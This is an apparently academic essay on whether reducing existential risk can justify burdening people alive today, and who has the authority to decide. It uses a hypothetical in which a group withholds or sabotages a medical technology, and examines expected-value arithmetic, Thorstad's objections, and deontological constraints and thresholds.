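# Whether reducing existential risk can justify disadvantaging people alive today, and who may decide

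## Two questions about risk reduction that costs other people

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Existential risk is the probability of such an event. Measures that reduce this risk often disadvantage people alive now. Money spent on pandemic defences can't be spent on malaria clinics, and a laboratory that withholds a dangerous technology also withholds any benefits it would have brought. Some philosophers hold that avoiding existential catastrophe matters more than almost anything else. One question is whether, if they are right, it is permissible to leave living people worse off for that purpose. Another is whether a small group may act on this view when most of the people disadvantaged do not hold it.

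### The catastrophe, and why people care about it

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to drastically and permanently reduce its potential. Because the loss must be permanent, Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as a risk humanity could endure and later recover from, though he added that this did not make either acceptable. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and inescapable dystopia.

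Extinction alone is a poor definition of existential catastrophe, as Greaves (2023) shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, so the definition would have to specify premature extinction. Extinction would also not obviously be a disaster if successors with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being took our place. And some events would be similarly bad even if people survived them: a nuclear war or pandemic that reduces the survivors to subsistence forever, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, or a change in climate that permanently shrinks the number of people the Earth can support. The word "humanity" can also be read too narrowly. Ord explains, in a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, that he does not mean to exclude animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*.

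Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023) distinguishes this weak form from a strong form, which holds that it is *the* key priority. The best-known defence of the strong form, *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021), limits the claim to the most important decisions people face today, meaning how a society or an individual spends money and which career a person chooses. The paper's "far future" begins at a surprisingly distant date, such as a century from now. The main support for the view is the number of people who might live after that date.

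One can be a longtermist without putting existential risk first. *Beyond Existential Risk (2026)* argues that many other interventions can also change the long-run future substantially, so that even an altruist who is impartial between times should not make risk reduction the sole priority. And one can care about existential risk without being a longtermist. Ord offers several grounds for concern, which EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* sets out, and only some of them look forward:

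- The present. Extinction in our time would cut short the life of everyone alive and probably cause many of them great suffering. This is reason enough to care even if future people do not count morally at all.
- The past. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman, described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. A generation that let the partnership end would fail the people who built up what it inherited.
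- The future. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the second step, from 99% to 100%, by far the greater loss, because of everything that would then never happen.

Ord also appeals to the possibility that humans are the only rational beings in the universe, and to "civilizational virtues" such as prudence and patience. He leaves open whether these virtues matter in themselves or only help to diagnose our weaknesses (quoted in Sandberg 2025, *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*).

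People who accept one of these grounds have a reason to want less risk, but not necessarily a reason to put reducing it ahead of everything else. Someone who cares only about people alive today may rank it beside other large problems, and its priority then depends largely on how cheaply anyone can reduce the risk. People also disagree more deeply about how bad extinction would be, and Torres (2025) distinguishes three positions. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of how it comes about, through the deaths and suffering involved. On further-loss views, including Parfit's, the absence of later generations is a further loss. Pro-extinctionists think that non-existence would be better.

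### What does not follow from "it would be better"

Suppose the further-loss view is correct and some measure would improve humanity's prospects. People often conflate three claims about such a measure: that it would be *better* if it went ahead, that carrying it out is *permissible* given what it does to the people it disadvantages, and that a particular agent has the *authority* to carry it out on everyone's behalf.

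Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* describes a logical gap between what would be better and what is permissible. Many people think it is wrong to bring about some good results because nobody could do so without violating someone's rights. Many also think a person may decline to produce the best result when it would require too great a sacrifice from her. The first belief is the one that threatens the permission to burden others, since the second concerns what a person must do and how much others may demand of her. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the gap exists. They defend strong longtermism both as a claim about value and as a claim about what people ought to do, and they use an additional argument, based on the size of the stakes, to get from the first claim to the second. Mogensen thinks that argument fails.

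The step to authority needs a different argument. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which those are. He denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he argues against giving economists more votes on the ground that they know best. Even if they do, he replies, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, and nobody can expect those citizens to accept the economists' expertise as a ground for ruling them. But in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he says that there can be legitimate bosses, and that in some cases the person in charge can give a satisfactory answer to the question of what makes them boss.

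In *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Enoch sets out the terms Estlund applies to the state. A state is legitimate if the process that produced its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them. It has authority if its commands can create duties. A private group that quietly keeps a technology off the market does not command anybody, so this sense of authority is slightly too narrow here. The issue is whether the group has the standing to decide for other people who must live with the result.

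Whether a burden is permissible is a separate question from whether the person or body imposing it has the authority to do so. A parliament with every right to set taxes may still set an unjust one. A thief who takes a tenth of a rich man's income and sends it to famine relief leaves him no worse off than a fair tax for the same purpose would, but the thief has no authority to tax him. A rough way to keep the questions separate is to hold the burden fixed and change who imposes it. If an elected legislature, after open debate, kept a medical technology from patients to lower existential risk, the patients could still object to what they had lost, but they would have a much weaker complaint about who had decided.

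Ord opens *The Precipice* with a case in which few people ask who had the authority to decide. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer consented. On the flotilla's other three submarines, the consent of the captain and political officer would have been enough for a launch. But B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent was also required, and he refused. Had he agreed, a full-scale nuclear war might well have followed. Arkhipov's refusal was within his powers as an officer. If a sailor on one of the other submarines had instead disabled its torpedo against orders, the outcome would have been just as good, but he would have held no office that entitled him to decide.

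### Four ways to leave someone worse off

Disadvantaging a person means leaving her worse off than she would otherwise be. Policies that reduce risk can do this in different ways, and many moral views treat the differences as important.

The seemingly mildest way to disadvantage people is to withhold a benefit. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, so if a billion dollars goes to risk reduction instead of bednets, roughly 250,000 people die who could have been saved. Whether this disadvantages them depends on what would otherwise have happened to the money. If it would have bought bednets, they are worse off. If it would have been wasted, which is the baseline Greaves and MacAskill use, nobody is made worse off, though some people who could have been saved are not.

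Imposing a cost is different because it takes away something that a person already has. A tax is the ordinary example.

A third way is to expose people to risk. A laboratory that grows dangerous viruses to develop vaccines puts its neighbours in some danger, though most of them will probably never be harmed. Small risks of death are part of daily life. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries a one-in-a-million risk of death.

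Finally, an agent can inflict outright harm, either as a means or as a side effect. Mogensen discusses two train cases that illustrate the difference. In one, somebody diverts a train away from five people onto a track where it will kill one. That harm is a side effect, because the five would have been saved even if the side track had been empty. In the other, somebody pushes a bystander in front of the train so that her body stops it, and the harm to her is a means of saving the five.

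### A medical technology that also raises the risk of extinction

In a hypothetical case, a small group can prevent the release of a new medical technology. A million patients have a fatal illness, and the technology would give each of them a 10% chance of being saved. It would also add one in a million to the probability of human extinction, perhaps because the same technique makes it easier to build a pathogen. The group knows both figures, and if it withholds the technology, nobody else will release it.

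The usual way to compare the options is by *expected value*, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. If the group withholds the technology, the expected loss among the patients is a million times 10%, or 100,000 lives. Extinction would kill all eight billion people alive, so reducing its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 expected lives. Counting only the living, the group's intervention therefore causes a net loss of 92,000 expected lives. It has the higher expected value only if the future people whom extinction would prevent from existing also count. If they count equally with the living, there would have to be more than about 92 billion of them.

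These averages come from different distributions of outcomes. If the patients' chances are independent of one another, the technology would save very nearly 100,000 of them, though nobody can tell in advance which ones. Withholding the technology has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and saving everyone, and otherwise prevents no extinction, so the 8,000 lives are an average that matches neither outcome.

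The sums also depend on *aggregation*, which means adding up many people's gains and losses so that enough small ones can outweigh a large one. Each patient loses a 10% chance of survival. Each living person, patients included, gains protection from a risk about as large as that of a 35-mile bicycle ride, which is 100,000 times smaller than a patient's loss. These gains are comparable to the patients' losses only when added up over billions of people, living or future.

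The case has two versions. In one, the group invented the technology and never releases it. In the other, a different team invented it and is about to make it available, and the group sabotages the work. The numbers are the same in both versions, but the inventors withhold a benefit, while the saboteurs cut off help that was already on its way and wreck something that belongs to other people. The group doesn't use the patients' deaths as a means in either version, since its plan would work just as well if every patient recovered through some other treatment. Releasing the technology also burdens others, because it exposes billions of people, most of whom don't need the treatment, to a slightly higher risk of death.

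The difference between the versions matters most to people who believe in *constraints*, moral rules against treating people in certain ways even when doing so would have better results. A rule against destroying other people's work clearly applies to the saboteurs. It is less clear which rule, if any, the silent inventors break. Some constraints may be absolute. Immanuel Kant, for example, held that one must not lie even to save a friend's life. On other views a constraint has a *threshold*, an amount of good at stake above which it may be broken. It then matters a great deal whether future people count towards that amount.

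When Greaves and MacAskill argue that the best options overall are also among the best for the far future, they first remove any that do net expected harm in the near term, a step they consider innocuous for their purposes. They would therefore remove sabotage with an expected loss of 92,000 lives among people alive today.

To justify their authority to decide, the inventors can at least point to the control people ordinarily have over their own discoveries, which the saboteurs cannot do. Neither group has asked the patients or the billions of others whose survival it believes it is protecting. If several groups could each carry out the sabotage, only one would need to act, so the decision would fall to whichever group viewed the idea most favorably. Philosophers call this tendency the unilateralist's curse.

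## The argument from the size of what is at stake

In the medical case, withholding the technology has the higher expected value only if at least 92 billion or so future people count equally with the living. Many longtermists believe that the future could hold far more people than that. A simple version of their argument has five premises, though not every longtermist accepts the last one:

1. If humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, a vast number of people may live in the future, most of them with good lives.
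2. An additional person with a good life makes the world better.
3. Goods add up across people, so a million good lives are worth a million times as much as one.
4. A chance of a good outcome is worth the value of that outcome multiplied by its probability.
5. People ought to do whatever has the highest expected value.

The premises about value and probability imply that a tiny reduction in existential risk can be worth more than almost anything else a person could achieve. Only the premise that people ought to do whatever has the highest expected value turns this into an instruction to sacrifice the patients. Someone who believes in constraints could accept the other four and still think it wrong to sabotage the technology. (A weaker premise would be enough to make the sacrifice permissible, namely that nobody acts wrongly by bringing about the best expected result. People who believe in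 constraints reject that too.)

### A hundred million lives from a tiny change in probability

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) sets out a well-known version of the arithmetic, from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), before attacking it. Suppose that humanity never leaves the Earth, and that a billion people live here at any one time for the next billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸, or a hundred million, lives in expectation. Bostrom regarded this as conservative, since it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. He estimated that there could be at least 10³² human lives if humanity settled the stars.

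The medical technology would add one in a million to the probability of extinction, a hundred times the change in Bostrom's example. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, withholding it saves ten billion expected lives, while the patients lose 100,000. On these figures it would be better to withhold the technology even if it were certain to cure every patient, and even if there were a thousand times as many patients. Ten billion is also more than the number of people alive, so by this arithmetic any loss to the living could be justified unless it was large enough to endanger the future people as well.

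Moderate objections make little difference when the numbers are this large. If a future life counted for only a thousandth as much as a present one, withholding the technology would still save the equivalent of ten million lives. To change the conclusion, an objector has to exclude most future people from the calculation or deny that the calculation settles what to do. Some philosophers think that adding happy people to the world is neither good nor bad. If they are right, the comparison in the medical case is again 8,000 expected lives against 100,000, however long humanity might last. Others object to adding up small gains across many people, or to letting tiny probabilities of enormous gains dominate decisions.

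### How much the present generation should give up

Counting expected lives is a crude way to measure sacrifice, since most disadvantages fall well short of death. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, measure it in welfare instead. (An axiology is a theory of what makes one outcome better than another.) They compare two outcomes. In one, the present generation fares better but an existential catastrophe prevents the future population from existing. In the other, the present generation fares worse and the future people exist. They then define the price of avoiding the catastrophe in two ways:

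- The greatest loss worth accepting. Hold fixed how well off present people would be if the catastrophe happened, and ask how far their welfare could fall before avoiding it stopped being worthwhile.
- The greatest improvement worth forgoing. Hold fixed how well off present people would be without the catastrophe, and ask how much better off they would have to be in the other outcome to make the catastrophe worth allowing.

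Their illustration has ten billion people in the present generation and 10¹⁷ in the future. A very good human life has a welfare of 2, which they assume will be the average for future people. They set the present generation's average at 1.5 for the loss and at 1 for the improvement.

A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, values the future population at 2 × 10¹⁷ units. To secure that future, she should therefore accept a loss of up to 20 million units for each living person, or ten million times the welfare of a very good life. If she also multiplies value by probability, even a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of catastrophe would be worth 20 units per person to her.

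Average utilitarians rank outcomes by average welfare, so they might seem to have an easy way out. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise all of them to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. A total utilitarian prefers the new people once there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. An average utilitarian prefers to help the existing people however many new ones there could be. But her answer to the question about the price of avoiding catastrophe depends on which way she measures it, and on who else exists:

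| Theory of value | Greatest loss worth accepting, per living person | Greatest improvement worth forgoing, per living person |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 20 million | 20 million |
| Average utilitarianism, counting only present and future people | 5 million | 1 |
| Average utilitarianism, with 10¹³ others in the background | about 20 million | about 2,000 |
| Average utilitarianism, with 10²⁰ others in the background | about 20 million | about 20 million |

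The gap between 5 million and 1 arises because each person's effect on an average depends on how many people there are. If the future people exist, the present generation is only one ten-millionth of the population, so even terrible suffering among its members barely lowers the average. If the catastrophe happens, present people are the whole population, and any improvement in their lives raises the average by the full amount. An average utilitarian would therefore accept enormous losses to present people to prevent the catastrophe, but would also let it happen to give each of them slightly more than one extra unit.

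The "others" are creatures who exist whichever option we choose, and Tarsney and Thomas argue that an average utilitarian has to count them too. Past mammals alone, weighted by lifespan and number of brain cells, are equivalent to more than 10¹³ humans. The larger figure applies if there are a thousand other civilisations as big as ours could become. Once this background population is large, helping the present generation barely changes the average, while adding a vast future population can still change it a lot. In the published version, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) conclude that arguments from the size of the future may therefore succeed in practice whether or not value is a simple sum.

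That conclusion holds only if future people are better off on average than the background population, whose welfare the illustration sets at zero. If they were worse off and the background population were large enough, an average utilitarian would count humanity's survival as bad. On some theories, adding a life improves the world only if its welfare reaches a certain level. If that level is 1.9, the sacrifice falls to a million units per living person, and if it is above 2, there is no reason of this kind to sacrifice anything. Tarsney and Thomas also leave aside *risks* of catastrophe, because people who reject simple sums have no agreed way to value uncertain outcomes. Still, their result suggests that average utilitarianism cannot be relied on to keep the sacrifice small.

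### Thorstad's objections to the numbers

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that total welfare is what matters and that people should maximize it. He still thinks the calculation goes wrong, because those who make it treat risk over the whole future as something people today control, overlook the other dangers that would remain, and assume that the population stays near the largest the environment could support.

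Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, or one in a hundred million, is a change in *cumulative* risk, the probability that a catastrophe happens at some time in the next billion years. People today mostly influence the risk in their own century. The risk per century would have to be about 1.8 in a million for humanity to have a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving ten million equally dangerous centuries. (Thorstad gives 1.6, but his formula yields 1.8.) Ord's estimate for the present century is one in six. If every century started at that level of risk, achieving Bostrom's small-sounding change would require making each one roughly a hundred thousand times safer.

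Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* presents a simple model of the dangers that remain. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving this century and a 64% chance of surviving the next one too, and on average it survives only four centuries. This assumption reduces Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives to four billion. In general, if each century has value *v* and carries a risk *r*, then lowering this century's risk by an amount *f* is worth *f* × *v* / *r*.

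In the medical case, *f* is one in a million. If the continuing risk *r* is 20%, withholding the technology gains five millionths of a century's worth of lives. That is 5,000 expected lives in Bostrom's scenario, which has a billion lives per century, and 50,000 with ten billion per century, which is closer to today's population. Withholding it loses 100,000 patients' lives in both cases, so at this level of risk even a total utilitarian should release the technology. With ten billion lives per century, she should withhold it only if *r* is below 10%.

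This is awkward for longtermists who argue that risk reduction is urgent because the risk is so high. If the risk stays high, humanity will probably die out within the next few centuries even if it survives this one. Thorstad illustrates the effect with a proposal by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie to spend $250 billion on reducing biological risks by 1%. On their most favourable assumptions about how common such catastrophes are, the programme costs between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumes that the total risk is 20% per century and that the programme reduces risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with his estimate of around $100 for the best global health charities.

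The argument also depends on the size of the future population. Fertility is falling in most of the world, and Thorstad cites projections in which only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe occurs. That is far below the 92 billion that the medical case requires. He accepts that such projections could be wrong, but he thinks it takes a lot of optimism to expect instead a population that fills the available space for millions of years.

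The best reply to the point about continuing danger is that we are living through a "time of perils", an idea Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Technology has given us the power to destroy ourselves before we have learned to control it, but if we get through the next few centuries, the risk will fall and stay low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then add an expected 160 centuries of human life. In the medical case, with ten billion lives per century, withholding the technology would save about 80 million expected lives.

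The value of the cut depends heavily on both conditions. If the later risk is 1%, the same cut is worth 1.6 centuries, and if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, it is worth about a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with someone who faces it every day this year. The person at risk for a weekend has good reason to spend heavily on safety, while the person at risk all year would do better to enjoy the time she has left.

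Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would make the world thousands of times safer. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, until the risk approaches zero. But the danger in that model comes from consumption, whereas most people who think the risk is high blame new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. Thorstad doesn't address the suggestion that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks.

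His objections show that the possible size of the future doesn't by itself make risk reduction astronomically valuable. Longtermists also need a view about how dangerous later centuries will be, though they don't need to be confident that the time of perils is real. Even a 1% probability of the favourable version above would alone contribute 800,000 expected lives in the medical case, eight times what the patients lose. But justifying the sacrifice then depends on multiplying a one-in-a-million change in risk by a small chance that the future is safe, and many people distrust expected value most in such cases.

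### The charge that the argument excuses present suffering

Other critics object to the reasoning even if the numbers are right. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Torres argues that longtermists reduce morality to a numbers game and so give themselves a "moral excuse" for playing down any disaster that humanity would survive, with climate change as the main example. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that if 10¹⁴ people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. Torres imagines them choosing between a button that makes this cut and one that saves a million living people, and concludes that they would have to flip a coin.

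Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), argues that on this reasoning a slightly better chance of avoiding extinction "would justify almost any means", including steps that kill millions of people in the near term. She accepts that not all longtermists contemplate such steps and that some oppose them, but she objects that longtermists offer few safeguards against them. She also charges that longtermism diverts attention from current misery and leaves the economic arrangements behind that misery unexamined.

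Torres cites a line in which Bostrom ranks reducing existential risk as "priority number one, two, three and four". The line comes from *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and Torres leaves out its opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom was describing what follows from a particular moral theory, and his defenders add that he is not a consequentialist himself. Torres also quotes his description of a collapse from which civilisation recovers as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In his next sentence, Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should regard both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad.

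The missing words show that Bostrom did not offer the ranking as advice to everyone. But a standard utilitarian does believe that people ought to do whatever has the highest expected value. If the numbers are right, she has to accept the conclusions that Torres and Crary find appalling, at least where the sacrifice really would have the best results. Longtermists who reject that premise can avoid those conclusions, but then Crary can fairly ask which limits they accept and how firm those limits are.

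Much of what Torres objects to in practice is a choice about where to give money. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom warns altruists against "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", a phrase the philosopher Peter Singer found harsh when applied to helping the global poor. Donors who follow this advice withhold a benefit from people they could have helped. That may be callous, but it is very different from destroying a cure, even though the same calculations can favour both. Crary doesn't estimate how much help for living people the argument has displaced, so her charge that it diverts attention from them is hard to assess.

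Crary has a more basic objection, which would make the arithmetic irrelevant. Longtermists assume that they can compare everyone's well-being from a detached point of view, across continents and millions of years. Crary thinks this method hides unjust relationships between people, which nobody can understand without knowing their history, and that the sums it produces are meaningless. Her examples show that two policies with the same total welfare can differ in justice, which counts against deciding what to do by expected value alone. They give much less support to the claim that the totals mean nothing. A government that must choose between pandemic defences and malaria clinics still has reason to ask how many people each would save.

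## Constraints against harming people, and whether high stakes override them

The same 100,000 patients die whether the inventors keep their discovery to themselves or the saboteurs wreck another team's work. Many people who would forgive the inventors would still condemn the saboteurs, and the usual explanation is that the saboteurs violate a constraint against harming people. Longtermists can answer that constraints are overridden when enough is at stake. Whether that answer works depends on which constraint the saboteurs break, how much good would override it, and whose good counts.

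### Doing harm, allowing it, and harming as a means

Most philosophers who believe in constraints accept the *Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, the view that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) use a case from Philippa Foot to show that this doctrine is not enough. You are driving to rescue five people from the tide, and you can reach them in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think you must stop. But if you drove on, you would be actively saving the five as well as killing the one, so comparing killing with letting die doesn't settle the matter. Following Shelly Kagan, MacAskill and Mogensen add a *harm-benefit asymmetry*, the view that the reasons against harming someone are stronger than the reasons to give somebody else an equal benefit.

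These principles favour the inventors, perhaps more than one would expect. If the inventors withhold the technology, they allow patients to die of an illness the inventors did not cause. If they release it, they expose everyone alive to an extra risk of extinction, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Suppose a death one causes counts ten times as much as a death one fails to prevent. Releasing the technology then counts as 80,000 deaths, still fewer than the 100,000 patients it would save. If the ratio is above 12.5, the inventors should withhold it, even if future people are not counted.

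One could object that whoever built the pathogen would be the one doing the harm. MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that this makes much difference. They argue that a dealer who sells weapons to a murderous dictator takes an active part in the killing, even though the dictator gives the orders and could have bought the weapons elsewhere. But the dealer knows what the weapons are for, whereas the inventors foresee only a remote chance of misuse.

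The same principles count against the saboteurs, who harm the patients in order to protect everyone else. An intruder who unplugs a ventilator kills the patient, even though her disease stops her breathing, so the saboteurs can't defend themselves just by saying that the illness does the killing and they only remove an obstacle to it. On Fiona Woollard's theory of the distinction between doing and allowing harm, removing a barrier that protects someone counts as doing harm if the barrier belongs to her. The saboteurs' case is less clear than the ventilator case because the technology doesn't belong to the patients yet. But it doesn't belong to the saboteurs either, and its owners were about to provide it.

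The patients' deaths would be a side effect of the sabotage. Many people think it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, which is why they accept diverting the train but not pushing the bystander in front of it. Foot's case shows that causing harm as a side effect can also be wrong. The death of the person on the path does nothing to help the five, and most people still think you may not drive on. The saboteurs would harm people as a means if they contaminated a clinical trial so that the deaths of a hundred volunteers would discredit the technology. That seems worse than breaking into a laboratory and destroying the equipment, though a hundred further deaths add very little to the total.

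### Greaves and MacAskill's argument from stakes

Greaves and MacAskill want to persuade people who believe in constraints as well as consequentialists. Their claim about what people ought to do, which they call *deontic strong longtermism*, is that in today's most important decisions one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and that brings much larger benefits then than in the near future. What somebody ought to do, in this sense, depends on how probable she should think the possible results are. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

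1. When the stakes are very high, there are no serious constraints, and the agent's personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, she ought to choose a near-best option. (A *prerogative* is a permission to put one's own interests ahead of the best outcome.)
2. The most important decisions people face today meet all of these conditions.
3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose a near-best option.

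Add the claim that the best options overall are the ones that are best for the far future, and deontic strong longtermism follows.

The first premise is modest enough to be compatible with thinking that a parent may always save her own child, or that nobody may ever torture. Most of the support for it comes from cases in which high stakes override prerogatives. In wartime, people plausibly lose their ordinary permission to enjoy luxuries, to live with their families and even to stay out of danger. Greaves and MacAskill also suggest that public morality is more consequentialist than private morality partly because governments usually have more at stake. Their only example of high stakes overriding a constraint is Kant's case of lying to save a friend, which hardly shows that high stakes override a rule against killing.

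The second premise is most plausible for choosing a career or spending a fixed charitable budget. A donor who moves her money from malaria clinics to pandemic defences violates nobody's rights. The argument's proponents also apply it to how much a society should spend on the future at the expense of the present. They see no serious constraint there, only a worry that morality could demand too much, to which they reply that rich societies are nowhere near any plausible limit on the sacrifice morality can require. But unlike a donor giving her own money, a society would make some members pay for a policy they opposed or lose services they depend on. Even if the total sacrifice is reasonable, that doesn't settle what the majority may impose on those members.

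Because of its condition about serious constraints, the argument does not support the saboteurs. It might support the inventors, if keeping quiet about one's own discovery breaks no serious constraint. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether longtermism could justify atrocities. The French Revolution may have made the world more liberal and democratic in the long run, but they think this would not justify the guillotine. Constraints this serious are plausibly absolute or nearly so, and there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good, as France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

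MacAskill takes the same position in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He denies that concern for the long term justifies violating people's rights. He argues that naive calculations that favour doing harm for its good consequences are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would have the best results.

The practical point is a good one, since real saboteurs could usually have warned the other team or lobbied for controls on the materials needed to build a pathogen. But in the medical case the group has no alternative, so the verdict depends on whether the constraint is close to absolute. Greaves and MacAskill don't argue at length that it is, and many people who believe in constraints would disagree with them. As *In defense of stakes sensitivity* points out, moderate forms of deontology (the family of views that includes constraints) allow enough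 good to override even the most serious constraints, so a moderate deontologist would have to consider how much good is at stake before ruling out the sabotage.

A longtermist also doesn't need the strong conclusion. Schmidt and Barrett note that the standard case for longtermism needs only a weighty duty to do good, which other duties can outweigh. That duty is enough to justify spending a lot more on pandemic defences, and it doesn't weaken the rule against wrecking other people's work.

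### How high the threshold would have to be

Suppose that a constraint against killing no longer applies once an act saves ten lives for every life it takes. The sabotage would kill 100,000 people, so it would have to save a million to be permissible. It would save only 8,000 expected lives if we count just the people alive today, which makes it clearly wrong, but ten billion if we also count 10¹⁶ future people, which is far more than the million required.

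The figures in between come from different assumptions about how dangerous later centuries will be. Every row below except the first and last assumes ten billion people per century. The right-hand column gives the highest threshold at which the sabotage would still be permissible.

| What counts | Expected lives saved | Lives saved per life taken |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8,000 | 0.08 |
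| Future people too, with a 20% risk of extinction in every century | 50,000 | 0.5 |
| The same, with a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries | about 850,000 | 8.5 |
| The risk certainly falls to 0.01% after two centuries | 80 million | 800 |
| 10¹⁶ future people | 10 billion | 100,000 |

In the third row, someone who only wants the best expected result would go ahead with the sabotage, but someone with a ten-to-one threshold would not. Thresholds make a practical difference in cases like this one, but much less if the future is expected to be enormous. To forbid the sabotage in the last row, the threshold would have to be higher than 100,000 to one, and anyone who set it that high would also have to refuse to kill one person to save a city of 100,000. Few people who believe in thresholds would accept that. Giving future people less weight does not help much either, because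 a ten-to-one threshold would forbid the sabotage only if they counted for less than a ten-thousandth as much as the living.

Any particular threshold is also hard to defend. If the threshold is ten to one, killing someone to save nine people is a grave wrong but killing her to save ten is permissible, and it is hard to see why one more person should make so large a difference. A believer in thresholds could reply that the boundary is vague, like the boundary of baldness. That seems right to me, but it doesn't help a group decide whether a particular act is above the threshold.

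### Whether people who may never exist count

Almost all the lives in the lower rows belong to people who will exist only if humanity survives. Whether these lives count towards a threshold depends on why constraints have thresholds.

One explanation is that the people an act would save have claims, and that enough of these claims can together outweigh the victim's claim not to be killed. People who are never born have no claims. If the saboteurs leave the laboratory alone and humanity dies out, they will have failed nobody. On this view only the 8,000 count, and the sabotage is wrong however large the future might have been. Hyde (2023), reviewing *What We Owe the Future*, makes a related objection to MacAskill's use of Kant. Hyde argues that when Kant wrote that we must treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means, he was thinking of living persons with moral autonomy, not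 of people who might one day exist.

The other explanation is that constraints matter a great deal, but not so much that we should let the world go to ruin to avoid breaking one. Whether the threshold is met then depends on how bad the outcome would be. Anyone who accepts the further-loss view, on which the absence of later generations makes extinction worse, should count the unborn when judging how bad it would be.

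Mogensen uses the *non-identity problem* to challenge the step from what is best for the far future to what people ought to do. What we do now affects who is born later, so most future people could not have had better lives under a different policy, because they would not have existed. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this objection would also undermine the case for acting on climate change, which governments clearly ought to do. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people who are not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are.

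The reply shows that we can have duties concerning people whose identities are not fixed, but not that we have a duty to make sure such people exist. If governments neglect the climate, somebody will live through the results, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. One can therefore support strict climate policy and still deny that the unborn count towards a threshold when the danger is extinction. Oddly, on this view the saboteurs would have a better case if the technology threatened permanent dictatorship rather than extinction, since billions of people would then exist and suffer under it.

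### A one-in-a-million chance of making a difference

Even if the unborn count, the saboteurs will almost certainly cause the deaths of about 100,000 patients without preventing an extinction. A rule that permits killing one person to save ten does not cover a case where the ten will probably be safe whatever happens.

MacAskill and Mogensen use a method from Seth Lazar that would extend the rule to such cases. The agent ranks outcomes by how strongly her moral reasons favour them, so killing someone ranks below letting someone die. She then weights each outcome by its probability. If killing counts ten times as heavily as letting die, the sabotage has a near-certain harm equivalent to a million lives lost and an expected gain of ten billion lives. The expected gain already accounts for the low probability, so that probability is not a further objection.

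Alternatively, one could permit a violation only when it has a reasonable chance of achieving the good meant to justify it. This rule is closer to how people think about emergencies. An air force that shoots down a hijacked airliner needs good grounds to believe the plane is heading for a city, and a one-in-a-million suspicion would not be enough. The rule also takes account of what would happen if people acted on the saboteurs' reasoning whenever they could. On average, a hundred billion patients would die for each extinction prevented, over twelve times the number of people alive today.

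Greaves and MacAskill discuss a similar worry about choosing between charities. Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it seems at least permissible to save the thousand. They think this is one of the most plausible ways their case for longtermism could fail.

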